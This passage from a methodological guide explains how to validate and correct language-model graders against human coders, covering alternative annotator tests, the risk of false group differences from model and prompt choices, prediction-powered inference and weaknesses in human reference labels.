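3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that coder, and the share on which the coder does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the coder's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost, and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.1 for crowd workers.
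5. Do the same for every other coder, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders.

With three coders, single items might turn out like this:

| Remaining coders | Coder set aside | Model | Closer to the remaining coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | Yes | No | Model |
| No, no | No | Yes | Coder |
| Yes, no | Yes | No | Tie |

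Suppose that over 100 items the model is closer on 8, the coder is closer on 15, and the other 77 are ties. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 85% and the coder's is 92%. The model beats this coder with the 20-point allowance for experts, because the 7-point gap is significantly below 20, but not with the allowance for crowd workers. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some prompt. They found that almost every model passed when the allowance was above 30 points and almost all failed when it was below 5.

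The basic test is risky for a checklist on which most items are met, because a grader that always says yes can pass. If three experts are each right 95% of the time and 90 of 100 items are met, such a grader would trail each expert by only 4 or 5 points on average and would very probably pass. Something like this happened in one of the datasets, where human raters had given the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model passed because it also gave mostly top scores, although its ratings over the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with the human ratings. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare answers more weight, and a checklist test should use it.

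*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that does not need the same people to code every item. The test repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the model passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. In the example with three experts, the grader that always says yes would fail because alpha is sensitive to rare answers and would drop from about 0.6 to below 0.3.

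Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17. Results varied greatly by task, with every model passing on restaurant reviews and none on a dataset about persuasion. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when agreement among the humans is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can then pass.

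Either test can help a team choose a grader. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used the original test to select graders for law exams. It found that taking the lowest of several models' scores consistently improved the grading, probably because this counteracts leniency much as a veto does. But passing means only that the model is about as good as another coder from the same group, so a careless model can pass if the coders are careless. Neither test reports false yes and false no answers separately.

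### Wrong conclusions from reasonable choices

People often grade documents to compare groups, for example to find whether European companies disclose more than American ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model's labels lead to the wrong conclusion in such comparisons. The term is modelled on "p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

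Baumann and colleagues used language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as classifying the economic position of sentences in British party manifestos. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o and all from before 2026, produced 13 million labels with five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses on these labels, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing statements than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels.

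The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. When human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of comparisons. When human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of comparisons and the opposite difference in 4%. The error rate ranged from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology.

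These figures may slightly overstate the problem. The human result is itself an estimate, and a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion even though the evidence has barely changed. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it.

A grader can produce a false difference between two groups if its error rates differ between them. For example, two groups of 40 companies might each meet 60% of a 40-item checklist. The grader's true positive rate is 0.95 for both, but its true negative rate is 0.7 for one group and 0.5 for the other, whose documents are vaguer. The average scores are then 69% and 77%, and the eight-point gap will be highly significant in an ordinary significance test. Grading more companies only makes the false result look more certain. A different model or a stricter prompt might have the same error rates for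 both groups and show no gap, or might grade the vaguer documents more strictly and reverse the gap.

Anyone who tries enough combinations of model and prompt can therefore often choose the result. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. Some combination hid a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a false difference was possible in about 70% of cases.

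The factors in the team's statistical model together explained just 15% of the variation in errors, and prompt style accounted for less than 1% of that explained portion. Detailed prompts, or prompts with examples, did not reliably reduce errors, but a paraphrase can still change an individual result. A team should choose its language model and prompt before it sees any scores, and then publish the results of every combination it tried.

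### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

If a team has graded a thousand documents and coded a few by hand, it can use both sets of answers. Prediction-powered inference starts from the model's average and corrects it by the average difference between people and model on the hand-coded sample:

estimate = model's average on all answers + average of (human answer − model's answer) on the sample

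Suppose the lenient grader from the 40-item example gives 40,000 answers, of which 87.6% are yes. People then code a random 400 of the same items, and 61.0% of their answers are yes, compared with 88.5% of the grader's answers on those 400. The estimated yes rate for the full set is 87.6 + 61.0 − 88.5 = 60.1%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's bias drops out because its average on a random sample has the same expected value as its average on the full set, so the two cancel in expectation. Unlike the correction with known error rates, this method does not need to take those rates from other documents.

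A poor grader adds noise as well as bias, so later versions multiply the model's answers by a weight in both places where they enter the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as one based on the human answers alone. With a weight of zero, the estimate is the average human answer.

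The model helps more when its answers follow the human ones more closely. In the example, the 400 human answers alone give a margin of error of 4.8 points. Adding the lenient grader's 40,000 answers, with the best weight, reduces this to 4.6 points, the same as coding about 443 answers by hand. A grader with both rates at 92% would reduce the margin to 2.6 points, the same as coding about 1,320 by hand.

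Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to comparisons between groups and other regressions. People code a sample of the answers, drawn so that each answer has a known chance of selection. The corrected value for each coded answer is the model's answer plus the difference between the human's answer and the model's, divided by that chance. Suppose yes is 1 and no is 0. If people code one answer in ten and the model wrongly answers yes, the corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. This value is meaningless for a single document, but over many documents such corrections offset the false yes answers that nobody checked.

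The answers that people check need not be a uniform sample. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) sends people more of the answers that the model is likely to have got wrong, judging by its stated confidence and its errors so far. In large samples, the estimate remains unbiased even if that confidence is badly calibrated, because the calculation accounts for the unequal chances of selection. Keeping the model's probabilities can also help, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using them instead of a plain yes or no affects how precise such estimates are.

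These correction methods cannot add information that the human sample lacks. Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections reduced the rate of false differences to the intended level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. An interval wide enough to reflect the uncertainty will often fail to show a real difference, and the remedy is to have people code more documents.

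### When the human reference is weak

These tests depend on the human answers, and there is good reason to doubt many of them. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 for 20 details about their human evaluations. Half of the papers reported seven or fewer. Only 46% gave a figure for agreement between the raters, and none calculated in advance how large a sample it needed. Mei and colleagues report their own coders' agreement on yes/no questions as 81% in one place and 73% in another.

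Even a low error rate in the reference can make a grader's measured true negative rate much too low when most items are met. Suppose 90% of the items are met and the coders are wrong 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they correctly mark 95 of the 100 unmet items as unmet, but also mark 45 met items as unmet. A perfect grader would answer yes to those 45, and the test would count them as false yeses. Its measured true negative rate would be 95 / 140, or 68%. If 60% of the items were met, the rate would be 93% with the same coder error rate.

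Replacing the human coders with more models doesn't solve this, because models share errors. Haman's benchmark of short posts about research uses only labels that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 (all 2025) agreed on, and Haman checked them afterwards. The best cheap models matched 97% to 99% of these labels. The benchmark leaves out every post the three models disagreed on, so these results give little evidence about borderline cases.

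It is better to correct the human reference. A third coder can review the answers on which the grader and the reference differ. The coder sees both answers and their evidence, but not which answer came from the model. The review also needs a random sample of the answers on which the two agree, mixed in with the rest. Reviewing only the disagreements can only move the reference closer to the grader, and leaves in place any errors the two share.

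Some differences will remain even after this. On the items about a question's clarity, the three experts in the survey study agreed on an average of only 66% of the answers. If trained people still disagree about an item after discussion, the team should rewrite its rule or remove it from the score, because using a better model won't clarify what the item was supposed to mean.
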